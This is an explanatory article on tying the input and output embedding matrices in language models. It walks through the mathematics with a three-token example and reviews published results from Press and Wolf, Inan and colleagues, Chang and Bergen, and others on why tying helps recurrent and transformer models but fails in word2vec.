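# Tied input and output embeddings in language models and the self-duality of token representations

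## What are input and output embeddings, and what does tying make equal?

A neural language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token it reads into a vector (a list of numbers), called the token's input embedding. To predict the next token, it scores each candidate using a vector for that token, called its output embedding. Weight tying is a design choice that makes a token's input and output embeddings the same vector, while an untied model learns two vectors per token.

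Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended tying for the recurrent networks of the time. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, used it in the first transformer, the architecture from which most current language models descend. More recent models differ in whether they tie. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among those that do. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, point out that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie, while those with 8 billion or more do not.

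### From a token to a prediction

Suppose a model has just read the token "Barack" and must give a probability to every token that could follow. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for this computation and the training procedure in under fifty lines. Only the first and the last few steps matter for tying.

The model has a fixed vocabulary of V tokens, and each vector has d coordinates. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives V = 128,256 and d = 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. The input embeddings form a matrix W_E with V rows and d columns, one row per token. To read the token "Barack", the model copies out its row. Many models then add information about the token's position in the text. GPT-2, for instance, adds a second learned vector that depends only on the position.

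This vector is the starting state for a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction from the current state and adds it to that state. One part of the layer, attention, uses the states at earlier positions, so the words before "Barack" can affect the prediction. Another part transforms each position separately. After the last layer, a normalisation step brings the state to a standard size. The result is the context vector h, which also has d numbers, and the model predicts the next token from h alone.

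To do so it needs the second matrix. The output embeddings form W_U, also with V rows and d columns here. (Many papers write it the other way round, with d rows, so that tying reads as "W_U equals W_E transposed".) The score of token t, its logit, is the dot product of its output embedding u_t with the context vector:

z_t = u_t · h

A dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the products. It is large when both vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Computing W_U h takes V dot products, one between h and each row of W_U.

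Logits can be any numbers, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Training then compares the prediction with the token y that came next. The cross-entropy loss at this position is −ln p_y. It is zero if the model gave y probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. A model that spread its probability evenly over the Llama vocabulary would have a loss of ln 128,256, or about 11.8. Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The entries of W_E and W_U are also parameters, so the model learns them this way and nobody sets them by hand.

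### A vocabulary of three tokens

The arithmetic fits on a page if V = 3 and d = 2. Let the model be tied, with these shared vectors:

- "Barack": (1, 0)
- "Obama": (0.8, 0.6)
- "the": (0, 1)

This example leaves out positions and normalisation for now. When the model reads "Barack", it looks up the vector (1, 0). If the layers added nothing to this vector, the context vector h would also be (1, 0), and the prediction would be as follows.

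| Candidate | Shared vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.46 |
| Obama | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.37 |
| the | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |

This prediction is poor because the most probable token after "Barack" is "Barack" itself. If the text continues with "Obama", the loss is −ln 0.37, or about 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 (ln 3) from guessing evenly among three tokens.

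If the layers add (3, 3) to the starting state, h becomes (4, 3). The logits are then 4, 5 and 3, and the probabilities are about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. "Obama" is now the most likely token, and the loss falls to about 0.41. The token vectors have not changed, but h now points in the same direction as the vector of "Obama" and is five times as long as before. The extra length spreads the logits further apart, which makes the prediction more confident.

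Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Adding any fixed vector a to every output embedding therefore changes no predictions, since each logit rises by the same a · h. With a = (0.5, 0.5) and h = (1, 0), the logits in the table become 1.5, 1.3 and 0.5, and the probabilities stay at 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. For this reason, Xu subtracts the vocabulary's average from the output matrix before analysing it. Adding a fixed vector to every input embedding, however, changes the state that reaches the first layer, and the layers would have to compensate for it. In a tied model, the shift applies to both the input and output embeddings, so a component shared by all tokens still affects the model's input even though it has no effect when the embeddings are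 used to compute output probabilities.

### What tying equates

Without tying, the input embedding matrix W_E and the output embedding matrix W_U are trained as separate parameters. Tying sets W_U = W_E = S, so one matrix serves both uses. The gradient for S is the sum of the gradients from its input and output uses, as Press and Wolf showed when they derived the update rules. The equality holds exactly for every token throughout training. Tying also removes a V-by-d matrix from the parameter count.

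Input and output embeddings that share the same parameters also share the same geometry. In the example, "Barack" and "Obama" have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and are about 0.63 apart, while "Obama" and "the" have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and are about 0.89 apart. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a tied model, these figures describe the tokens both as inputs and as candidates for prediction.

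On the output side, the logits of two tokens differ by (s_a − s_b) · h, which is at most the distance between their vectors times the length of h. Two tokens with nearly the same vector therefore get nearly the same score after every context, unless h is very long. On the input side, the layers start from nearly the same state for two such tokens. Because a tied model uses one matrix for both roles, it can't place two tokens close together on one side and far apart on the other, as an untied model can.

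Tying does more than save space, because input and output matrices trained separately do not seem to become equal. Lopardo and colleagues computed the cosine between each token's input and output embeddings in OLMo-1B-0724, an open model with untied matrices. The average was 0.012, so a token's two vectors were close to perpendicular. To test whether the matrices held the same arrangement of tokens in different orientations, they applied the best-fitting rotation of one onto the other, which raised the average to 0.440. The best-fitting linear map, which can also stretch and shear, raised it to 0.574. For Pythia-2.8B, another open untied model, the three figures were −0.001, 0.456 and 0.518. Even the higher figures are somewhat generous, since a fitted linear map finds a little agreement between unrelated matrices. The two roles do share structure, but this evidence suggests that the equality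 in a tied model comes from the constraint rather than from training.

### What tying leaves free

Tying constrains the token vectors, not the states. When the model reads "Barack", the state that enters the layers is the row of S for "Barack", and the state that leaves them is h. The equation W_U = W_E does not require h to resemble that row. In the example, the row was (1, 0) and h was (4, 3). A tied model therefore need not predict the token it has just read, even though a token's vector generally has a large dot product with itself.

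The freedom comes entirely from the layers. Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, has no layers, so the vector it looks up goes straight into the dot products. Tying its input and output vectors produces the failure in the table above, in which every word predicts itself as a neighbour, and training can avoid this only by distorting the vectors. Press and Wolf found that tying did make word2vec's vectors worse, but argued that the objection to tying does not apply to language models with layers, because the layers separate the two roles.

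The context vector can also depend on everything earlier in the text. "Barack" has one row in S but a context vector for each text in which it occurs. S has V fixed rows, while the number of possible context vectors is unlimited, and setting parameters equal does not determine where those vectors lie relative to the rows.

### The final gain and the scaling of inputs

Real models depart from the plain equation in two places. The more important one is the final normalisation, which the example left out. In the Llama and Qwen models it is RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation. RMSNorm divides the state by a measure of its size and then multiplies each coordinate j by a learned number γ_j, the gain. Write n for the state after the division and before the gain. The logit of token t in a tied model is then

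z_t = Σ_j s_tj (γ_j n_j) = Σ_j (γ_j s_tj) n_j

The two sums are equal, so the choice between them is a matter of notation. On the left, the gain belongs to the context vector, and the output embedding is the plain row of S. On the right, the gain belongs to the token vectors, and the model scores n with rescaled rows. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses the second form and calls a rescaled row the "effective readout vector". Older models such as GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates and adds a learned offset. The subtraction can move into the token vectors in the same way, while the offset gives each token a bonus or penalty that does not depend on the context.

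If all gains were equal, the copies would differ from S only in length. Unequal gains change the angles, and can change which tokens are neighbours. With gains of 1 and 2, the effective output vectors in the example are (1, 0) for "Barack", (0.8, 1.2) for "Obama" and (0, 2) for "the". As inputs, "Obama" and "Barack" still have a cosine of 0.8, and "Obama" and "the" have a cosine of 0.6. As effective outputs, the pairs have cosines of about 0.55 and 0.83. The nearest neighbour of "Obama" therefore changes from "Barack" to "the", even though the model's input and output matrices are identical.

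So a statement about angles between output embeddings is incomplete unless it specifies whether they include the gains. The gains can change the embeddings only in limited ways, because the same d gains apply to every token and cannot move one token while leaving the rest in place. Qwen3-1.7B, a tied model, has 2,048 gains and some 311 million entries in the shared matrix. The input side has similar factors. In GPT-2 and its relatives, each layer first normalises the state and applies its own gains, so the first layer also operates on a rescaled copy of the looked-up vector. The layers add their corrections to the original, unscaled vector.

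The other departure is a constant scaling factor. Vaswani and colleagues shared one matrix between the input and output sides of their translation model, but multiplied the vectors by the square root of their dimension d on the input side. With d = 512, the factor is about 22.6. Because it is the same for every coordinate and token, it preserves the angles between input embeddings and increases all distances in the same proportion. It also makes the embeddings larger relative to whatever the model adds to them, starting with the positional vector. In this model, the positional vector consists of 256 pairs of sines and cosines, so its length is always 16. A token vector of length 1 would be much shorter than that without the scaling, but is longer with it. Vaswani and colleagues give no reason for the factor, but this is its most obvious effect.

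### Two relations called duality

In linear algebra, a dual vector takes another vector and returns a number. An output embedding is a dual vector in this sense because it is used only to turn a context vector into a score. An input embedding is the first state that the layers receive. "Duality" in token representations can refer to either of two relations, which have different causes.

One is the relation between a token's input embedding and its output embedding. Tying makes the two embeddings equal, up to the gains and scale factors just described, so no experiment is needed to confirm this in a tied model.

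The other relates a token's output embedding to the contexts in which that token comes next. The class mean of "Obama" is the average of the context vectors at all positions where the next token is "Obama". Subtracting the average of all tokens' class means gives the centred class mean, which keeps only what is particular to "Obama". The output layer is self-dual if every token's output embedding points in the same direction as its centred class mean. The term comes from work on neural collapse, a set of regularities in classifiers trained far past zero error. Training may or may not produce self-duality in this sense, so one has to measure it.

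Neither relation implies the other. Suppose that in the tied example the centred class mean of "Obama" is (3, 4). Its cosine with the shared vector (0.8, 0.6) is 0.96, which is close to 1 but not equal to it, so the model is not self-dual even though its input and output matrices are the same. An untied model with the same output vector and a centred class mean of (4, 3) meets the condition exactly for this token, whatever its input vector for "Obama" is.

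## Why did tying improve early language models?

Researchers used one matrix for both input and output embeddings years before anyone published an argument for doing so. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) describes a forerunner of the idea. Its main network learned a vector for each word it read, but most of its parameters were in a separate output layer. Bengio and colleagues noted that this layer made no use of similarities between the words it predicted, and they described a variant that used the same vector for a word whether reading or predicting it. The variant took each candidate word's vector as an extra input, alongside the vectors of the preceding words, and computed a single score for how well they fit together.

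Mnih and Hinton (2008), in *A Scalable Hierarchical Distributed Language Model*, described a model from their earlier work that is closer to modern tying. This log-bilinear model multiplies the vector r_i of each preceding word by a matrix C_i for its position, adds the results, and scores each candidate w with a dot product:

r̂ = Σ_i C_i r_i

score of w = r̂ · r_w + b_w

The term b_w accounts for how common the word is. The vectors r_i and r_w come from the same matrix, so the model is tied. The matrices C_i let the prediction r̂ point in a different direction from the vectors of the words just read, much as the layers do in a transformer. Mnih and Hinton gave no reason for sharing the vectors, and Press and Wolf later remarked that nobody had tested how sharing them affected this model.

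Two groups made the arguments independently in 2016. Press and Wolf were one, and Inan, Khosravi and Socher were the other. The second group's paper, *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, built on a report that two of them had written for a Stanford course.

### Soft targets built from input embeddings

Inan and colleagues started from a weakness of the usual one-hot training target, which is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. Cross-entropy compares the model's probabilities with this target, and its gradient lowers the logit of each wrong token in proportion to the probability the model gave it, regardless of the token's meaning. If the next token is "August" and the model gave "September" and "carpet" a probability of 0.1 each, the gradient lowers both logits by the same amount.

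They therefore added a target that gives partial credit to similar words. Write x_k for the input embedding of token k, and y for the token that came next. The soft target for token k is

q_k = exp(x_k · x_y / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_j · x_y / τ)

The soft target is a softmax over the dot products between the correct token's input embedding and every token's input embedding, each divided by a temperature τ. In the three-token example, with "Obama" as the next token and τ = 1, the soft target is 0.33 for "Barack", 0.40 for "Obama" and 0.27 for "the". The one-hot target would be 0, 1 and 0. Higher temperatures flatten the soft target. At τ = 20, the value Inan and colleagues used in their main experiments, all three numbers are within 0.004 of one third.

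The second loss term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and the model's probabilities at the same temperature, p̂_k = exp(z_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ). It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of this term.

### From soft targets to a shared matrix

The derivation drops the ordinary loss and asks what the second term would do alone. Its slope with respect to the logit z_k is (p̂_k − q_k)/τ. When τ is large, all the exponents are small, and exp(a) is close to 1 + a. If the logits and the dot products also average about zero over the vocabulary, both denominators are close to V, which gives

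p̂_k ≈ (1 + z_k/τ) / V

q_k ≈ (1 + x_k · x_y/τ) / V

The slope is then (z_k − x_k · x_y) / (τ²V). It vanishes only when each logit equals the corresponding dot product. If training brings the loss to zero, this holds at every position in the text:

W_U h = W_E x_y

Each side is a list of V numbers. The lists that W_U can produce from all context vectors form its column space, which has d dimensions. The right-hand side always lies in the column space of W_E. If both matrices have full rank, meaning that none of their columns is a combination of the others, and if the text supplies d independent context vectors, the two column spaces must be the same.

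Inan and colleagues derived that W_U and W_E share a column space, which is weaker than equality. It means that W_U = W_E A for some d-by-d matrix A, so the logits W_U h equal W_E (A h). A network that outputs A h instead of h can therefore use W_E as its output matrix and make the same predictions. Inan and colleagues concluded that one may as well set W_U = W_E from the start and let the network learn the extra step. This conclusion follows only if the network can compute A h itself.

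### Which assumptions carry the result

The argument depends mostly on the choice of loss. The soft targets come from W_E, so a network that trains on them alone has to produce logits in the column space of W_E. Ordinary training uses one-hot targets, which don't depend on W_E, so the argument gives no reason to expect the logits to lie in that space.

Inan and colleagues demonstrated this dependence by training an untied recurrent network with 300 units per layer on 20,000 words. They measured the distance between the two column spaces on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (perpendicular). The distance was almost 1 with the ordinary loss alone, fell as they shifted weight to the soft-target term, and reached about 0.06 with that term alone. The temperature mattered less than the derivation suggests, since even τ = 2 brought the spaces close together.

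Deep transformers normally train on the one-hot loss, so they don't satisfy the central assumption. If W_U = W_E A held, a linear map would turn the input embeddings into the output embeddings exactly. As expected, the best linear map that Lopardo and colleagues fitted in OLMo-1B-0724 fell well short of that.

Training loss also cannot reach zero, because the same words can precede different next tokens. This failure matters less because, at high temperature, the best logits for a context are W_E times the average input embedding of the tokens that follow it, which still lies in the column space of W_E. The derivation also requires input embeddings as wide as the context vector and an output layer without a bias. The transformers described earlier meet both requirements by design. A deep network also has more layers in which to do what A does than the two-layer recurrent networks of 2016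 had.

The derivation makes tying a natural companion to soft targets, but it does not explain why tying should help a model that trains without them. Inan and colleagues found that it did help when they tested both changes on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with about 923,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 70 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 70 words, so lower is better. With neither change, their largest network scored 72.6 on the test text. Soft targets alone lowered this to 71.2, tying alone to 69.0, and the two together to 68.5. In their smallest network, soft targets helped more than tying, lowering perplexity from 87.3 to 82.9, while tying lowered it to 85.1.

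After the phrase "driving season in july and", the ten most probable words of the untied network without soft targets included no month. The network with tied embeddings and soft targets correctly ranked "august" first and gave "september" a probability of 0.05.

### What Press and Wolf measured

Press and Wolf tied the embeddings in existing models and kept the ordinary loss. They mainly tested a large LSTM (long short-term memory network, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries a state forward). It had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of length 1,500, so each embedding matrix had 15 million parameters, and tying reduced the model from 66 million to 51 million. The table gives perplexities before and after tying.

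| Model and text | Training perplexity | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Large LSTM, Penn Treebank | 37.8 → 48.5 | 78.4 → 74.3 |
| Recurrent highway network, Penn Treebank | 67.4 → 74.1 | 68.5 → 66.0 |
| Small LSTM, Penn Treebank | 38.0 → 36.4 | 114.5 → 112.4 |
| Small LSTM, text8 | 90.4 → 95.6 | 195.3 → 187.1 |
| Small LSTM, BBC | 28.6 → 30.1 | 110.8 → 106.8 |
| Small LSTM, IMDB | 71.3 → 75.4 | 94.3 → 94.8 |

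Tying lowered test perplexity in five of the six comparisons. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, tying alone made the small model slightly worse, and the model improved only when Press and Wolf also added a regularised projection.

Press and Wolf found that tying could save many parameters in translation models without visibly hurting performance. These models have an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation, so they have three embedding matrices: the encoder's input, the decoder's input and the decoder's output. Press and Wolf split English and French into a common set of word pieces, up to 90 percent of which occurred in both languages. This let them use a single matrix for all three, which they called three-way weight tying.

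The English-French model shrank from 168 to 80 million parameters, and its BLEU score, which measures the overlap between a translation and a human reference, rose from 33.13 to 33.46. The English-German model shrank from 165 to 79 million parameters, and its score rose from 16.79 to 17.15. Tying only the decoder's two matrices gave scores of 33.26 for French and 16.54 for German. Press and Wolf described the performance of these models as similar, which is fair given such small differences.

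### Tying as regularisation

With tying, the large LSTM became worse at predicting its training text but better at predicting new text. This is the usual sign of regularisation, which means any measure that limits how closely a model fits its training data so that it does better on other data. If tying had simply made the model more capable or easier to train, perplexity should have fallen on both the training text and the new text.

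The untied LSTM had about 70 parameters for every training word, so it could easily overfit. It could lower its training loss by memorising coincidences in the text, such as which rare word happened to follow a certain phrase, but this did not help it predict other text. Tying removed 15 million parameters by using one embedding matrix for both input and output. The gap between training and test loss shrank from 0.73 to 0.43. Press and Wolf attributed the reduced overfitting to the smaller number of parameters.

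The tied recurrent highway network has a higher perplexity on its training text than on the test text, probably because dropout was active during the training measurement. Dropout, another regulariser, sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each training step. Leaving it on inflates the training perplexity of the two networks that use it, both with and without tying, so the direction of the change from tying is still informative.

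Regularisation does not explain the whole improvement, because tying also lowered training perplexity in the small LSTM on Penn Treebank, which had no dropout. One possible reason is that an untied model rarely updates the input vectors of rare words, whereas a tied model also trains them through their use as output vectors. Inan and colleagues argued that tying is "not simply a kind of regularization", but they based that claim on their soft-target loss. They too cited the smaller model size when explaining their measured gains.

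### What happens when a model sees each text once

Early language models were trained on the same small text many times, but large models now often make a single pass, or epoch, through a much larger one. On a first pass, the model computes its loss on each passage before training on it, so the training loss is practically a test loss. A regulariser then has little overfitting to correct, and may hurt performance by reducing the model's capacity. The part of tying's benefit that came from preventing overfitting should therefore shrink.

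Experiments support this for dropout. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, trained a transformer with 45 million parameters either ten times on 45 million tokens or once on 450 million. The single pass needed 20,000 steps to match the best loss that the repeated passes reached in 65,000, and adding dropout to it made the loss worse. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, found that BERT also did best without dropout, as did Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The analogy with tying is imperfect because dropout adds noise during training, while tying is a permanent constraint that also gives each vector more updates.

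Direct tests of tying are rarer. According to *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025), much research on pretraining includes few or no experiments on tying. The most relevant comparison is in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), for which Fedus, Narang and colleagues trained encoder-decoder transformers on about 34 billion tokens of web text without regularisation. Judging by the parameter counts, their 223-million-parameter baseline used one matrix for the encoder input, decoder input and decoder output embeddings.

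The baseline, which shared one matrix for all its embeddings, finished with a loss of 1.838 on held-out text. A version with three separate matrices and 273 million parameters finished at 1.834, and one that tied only the decoder's input and output did best, at 1.827. Repeated shorter runs varied by about 0.005, so the gap between full sharing and none is within that variation. An eighth of the way through training, full sharing had been slightly ahead, at 2.182 against 2.195. These results fit the prediction that the advantage fades, but Fedus and colleagues do not state how often the models saw each text, and they did not test decoder-only models such as GPT-2.

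The amount of training text also seems to affect whether tying helps when a model reads the text repeatedly, although the evidence conflicts. Baevski and Auli (2018), in *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*, trained 16-layer transformers on WikiText-103, which has about 100 million words, and on Billion Word, which has 768 million. For models that read word pieces, tying improved test perplexity on WikiText-103 from 24.25 to 23.45 but worsened it on Billion Word from 27.13 to 27.51. For models that read whole words and gave rare words shorter vectors, tying improved perplexity on both datasets, from 21.74 to 20.51 and from 26.49 to 25.58. The whole-word models had vocabularies of about 260,000 and 800,000 words, compared with about 33,000 word pieces, so they had many more rare entries to overfit. On WikiText-103, Baevski and Auli found that tying helped every model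 on rare words, and they thought regularisation was the likely cause.

A result from Inan and colleagues points the other way. They trained their small network on WikiText-2, which has about two million words, and separately on each half of it. Soft targets reduced perplexity by between 3 and 4 percent on the halves, but by only about 2 percent on the full text. Tying reduced it by 4 and 5 percent on the halves, and by about 5 percent on the full text. But two million words is still very little text, and the network went through it many times. The prediction for single-pass training is plausible and has some support, but none of these experiments compared tied and untied models while changing only the number of passes.

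### Adoption by the first transformers

Transformers adopted tying when models still commonly trained on repeated passes over the same data. The original transformer used it, and according to Lopardo and colleagues, so did the later models GPT-2 and BERT, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Komatsuzaki says BERT trained for 40 epochs and estimates either 20 or 100 for GPT-2, whose developers did not report the number. Both models also trained with dropout at a rate of 0.1.

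## Can one vector per token serve both for reading and for predicting?

When embeddings are tied, the model relies on its layers to turn the vector of the token just read into a prediction of some other token. A tied model with no layers shows most clearly how much the layers have to do.

### A tied model without layers

Without layers, positions or normalisation, the context vector after token i is simply s_i. The logit of token j is then

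z_ij = s_i · s_j

The vectors from the earlier example, "Barack" (1, 0), "Obama" (0.8, 0.6) and "the" (0, 1), give these logits:

| Token just read | Logit of "Barack" | Logit of "Obama" | Logit of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Obama | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| the | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

If all vectors have equal length, every token predicts itself, because no vector scores higher against s_i than s_i does, its cosine with itself being 1. Unequal lengths help only a little. A longer neighbour can score higher against s_i than s_i does, but the token with the longest vector in the vocabulary always predicts itself. In any pair, at least one token's score with itself is at least as high as its score with the other, because s_i · s_i + s_j · s_j is at least 2 s_i · s_j.

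The table is also symmetric, since a dot product gives the same result in either order. "Obama" after "Barack" scores 0.8, and so does "Barack" after "Obama". The softmax probabilities differ slightly (0.37 and 0.33) because each row has its own total, but in a long text sampled from the model's predictions, both orders would appear equally often. "Barack Obama" and "Obama Barack" would each make up about 12 percent of neighbouring pairs. This symmetry holds for every tied model without layers. In the long run, token i's share of the text is proportional to Σ_k exp(z_ik). Multiplying this share by the probability of j after i cancels the softmax denominator and leaves exp(z_ij), which is the same in both directions.

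### What a rotation changes

Suppose the model rotates each vector anticlockwise by about 36.9 degrees before computing the scores. This rotation takes (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), so the context vector after "Barack" now equals the vector for "Obama".

| Token just read | Context vector | Logit of "Barack" | Logit of "Obama" | Logit of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
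| Obama | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| the | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

With the same shared vectors as before, "Barack" now predicts "Obama", and "Obama" predicts "the". The scores are also no longer symmetric, since "Obama" scores 1.0 after "Barack" but "Barack" scores only 0.28 after "Obama". "The" still predicts itself because no other token's vector lies further round in the direction of the rotation.

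A transformer can reach the same context vectors by adding corrections. For "Barack", the correction is (−0.2, 0.6), which removes a fifth of the token's own vector and adds a perpendicular component of 0.6. Real layers are more flexible than a rotation because they can compute a different correction for each token and context.

### The direct path through a transformer

Because each layer adds its correction to the current state, the context vector is the sum of the input embedding and all the corrections. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. If e_i is the input embedding of the current token and c_1 to c_L are the corrections from L layers, the logit of token j, leaving normalisation aside, is

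z_j = u_j · e_i + u_j · c_1 + … + u_j · c_L

Elhage and colleagues call the first term the direct path. It is the score the model would give if the layers added nothing, and it depends only on the current token. They argue that in a model without layers, the best use of the two matrices is to approximate bigram log-likelihoods, the logarithms of how often each token follows the current one. In deeper models, the direct path fills in the bigram statistics that the layers leave out, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". They add that one should not expect the output matrix, though often called the "unembedding", to invert the input matrix.

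This account works for an untied model, which can choose u_Obama to match e_Barack without also matching u_Barack to e_Obama. In a tied model, the direct path is s_i · s_j, so it has both faults of the layerless model. It can raise the score of "Obama" after "Barack" only by equally raising the score of "Barack" after "Obama". The gains in a final RMSNorm do not change this, because they weight each coordinate the same way whichever token comes first.

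The layers of a tied model therefore have to supply the word order and overcome the token's score for itself. In the earlier example, the layers added (3, 3) to the vector of "Barack", and the logits split as follows.

| Candidate | From the direct path | From the layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Obama | 0.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| the | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Here the layers outweigh the token's own vector without removing it. The final normalisation makes this easier because it divides the whole sum by its size, so large corrections shrink the direct path's contribution. The layers could also cancel the vector by adding its negative, as the rotation partly did.

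### The turn in the first layer

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, measured how far each layer rotates the hidden state in GPT-2, which ties its input and output embeddings, and in Pythia, which does not. They recorded the states of 128,000 tokens and fitted two linear maps at each layer, one from that layer's states back to the input embeddings and one forward to the final states. The eigenvalues of each map give the angles by which it rotates the space, and Chang and Bergen used the median angle as a rough distance.

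In GPT-2 large, the input embeddings were 70.5 degrees from the final states. After one layer, the states were 46.3 degrees from the final states and 56.2 degrees from the input embeddings. The first layer covered about a third of the angular distance to the final states.

Chang and Bergen also looked for the smallest part of each model that could predict the next token from the current one alone. They kept the embeddings and normalisation parameters, selected a small set of the other parameters, and set the rest to zero. About 10 million selected parameters were enough in every model, whatever its size. The losses of these subnetworks on individual tokens had a correlation of more than 0.95 with those of real bigram statistics. The first layer's position-by-position part held more of the selected parameters than any other part of the model. When Chang and Bergen removed the subnetwork from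 a full model, the model only repeated one frequent token. This is consistent with the model either predicting its own input or ignoring it.

In GPT-2, the first layer moves the state away from the token's embedding row, as tying requires. But tying can't be the reason, because the same rotation appears in Pythia, which is untied. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the first layer of the bigram subnetwork reduced the angle to the final states from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. These angles are between states, so they don't show how much of a token's score for itself remains in GPT-2. Still, if untied models rotate the state in the same way, tying probably requires little extra change from the first layer.

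### Why tying fails in word2vec

Word2vec has no layers that could transform a word's input vector before it is compared with output vectors. Its skip-gram version takes a word from a text and predicts the words within a few positions on either side, using the dot product between that word's input vector and the output vector of each candidate word.

Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, argued against sharing the two vectors. The word "dog" rarely occurs close to another "dog", so the model should give that pair a low score. If "dog" has a single vector v, the score is v · v, the square of its length, which cannot be negative. Word2vec usually learns by distinguishing real pairs of words from random ones, and turns a score z into the probability 1/(1 + e^−z) that a pair is real. For "dog" with "dog", this probability is at least one half, and equals one half only if v is zero.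 Press and Wolf concluded that training shortens the vector, and a short vector also has small dot products with all the words that "dog" does occur with.

Press and Wolf tested this on text8, an extract from Wikipedia. They compared the cosine similarities of word pairs with human ratings on five standard tests. The table gives the rank correlations, so higher is better.

| Test | Tied | Untied, input vectors | Untied, output vectors |
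|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Verb-143 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MEN | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Rare-Word | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Tying made word2vec's vectors worse on every test. A small LSTM that Press and Wolf trained on the same text showed no such loss, and its tied vectors scored 0.28 on SimLex-999, about the same as the better of the two matrices in the untied version. This fits the explanation that tying fails in word2vec because the model has no layers between input and output.

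### Reflected vectors in word2vec

Assylbekov and Takhanov (2019), in *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions*, replied that word2vec can share its vectors if it flips the signs of some coordinates on the output side. (The "context vectors" in their title are word2vec's output vectors.) They write w_i for the input vector of word i and c_i for its output vector, and make three assumptions:

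- The input vectors are independent random draws from a Gaussian distribution that has no preferred direction.
- One orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles, turns every input vector into the output vector of the same word, so c_i = Q w_i.
- The probability of finding word i near word j is proportional to p_i exp(w_j · c_i), where p_i is the overall frequency of word i and falls with its frequency rank.

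Under these assumptions, the normalising factor is close to 1 for every word, which gives

w_j · Q w_i ≈ ln [ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ]

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information of the two words. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance and negative if less often. Word2vec's window extends equally far to both sides, so this quantity is the same for (i, j) as for (j, i), and Q must be symmetric. A symmetric orthogonal matrix is its own inverse. In a suitable basis, it keeps some coordinates and flips the sign of the rest.

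Assylbekov and Takhanov work out how many coordinates Q flips by arguing that the table of mutual information behaves like a large random symmetric matrix, whose positive and negative eigenvalues balance. The diagonal entries, which are each word's score with itself, then add up to about zero. If x_i is the part of the vector that Q keeps and y_i the part it flips, the score of two words is x_i · x_j − y_i · y_j, and the score of a word with itself is |x_i|² − |y_i|². These self-scores average zero if Q flips half the coordinates. They can also be negative, which removes Goldberg and Levy's objection.

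The argument depends mostly on the assumption that Q is orthogonal, because with symmetric windows an orthogonal Q must be a reflection. Assylbekov and Takhanov supported the assumption with Press and Wolf's finding that word similarities in one of word2vec's two untied matrices have a correlation of 0.77 with those in the other. That makes it plausible that a single rotation or reflection relates the two matrices, but does not establish it. They also checked the claim about eigenvalues on two real texts. The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly around zero, with a slight skew to the right, but the shape of their distribution did not match that of a random matrix with independent entries.

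For their test, they randomly chose which coordinates to flip before training, each with probability one half, and then trained a single set of vectors. This cut the model from 28 to 14 million parameters on text8, and from 87 to 44 million on a larger Wikipedia extract. The tied vectors did slightly worse than the untied ones in all eight comparisons with human similarity ratings. On WordSim, for example, the correlation fell from 0.681 to 0.637 on text8. The tied vectors did better in three of four comparisons on analogy questions ("a is to b as c is to what?"), with accuracy on one set rising from 28.6 to 31.9 percent.

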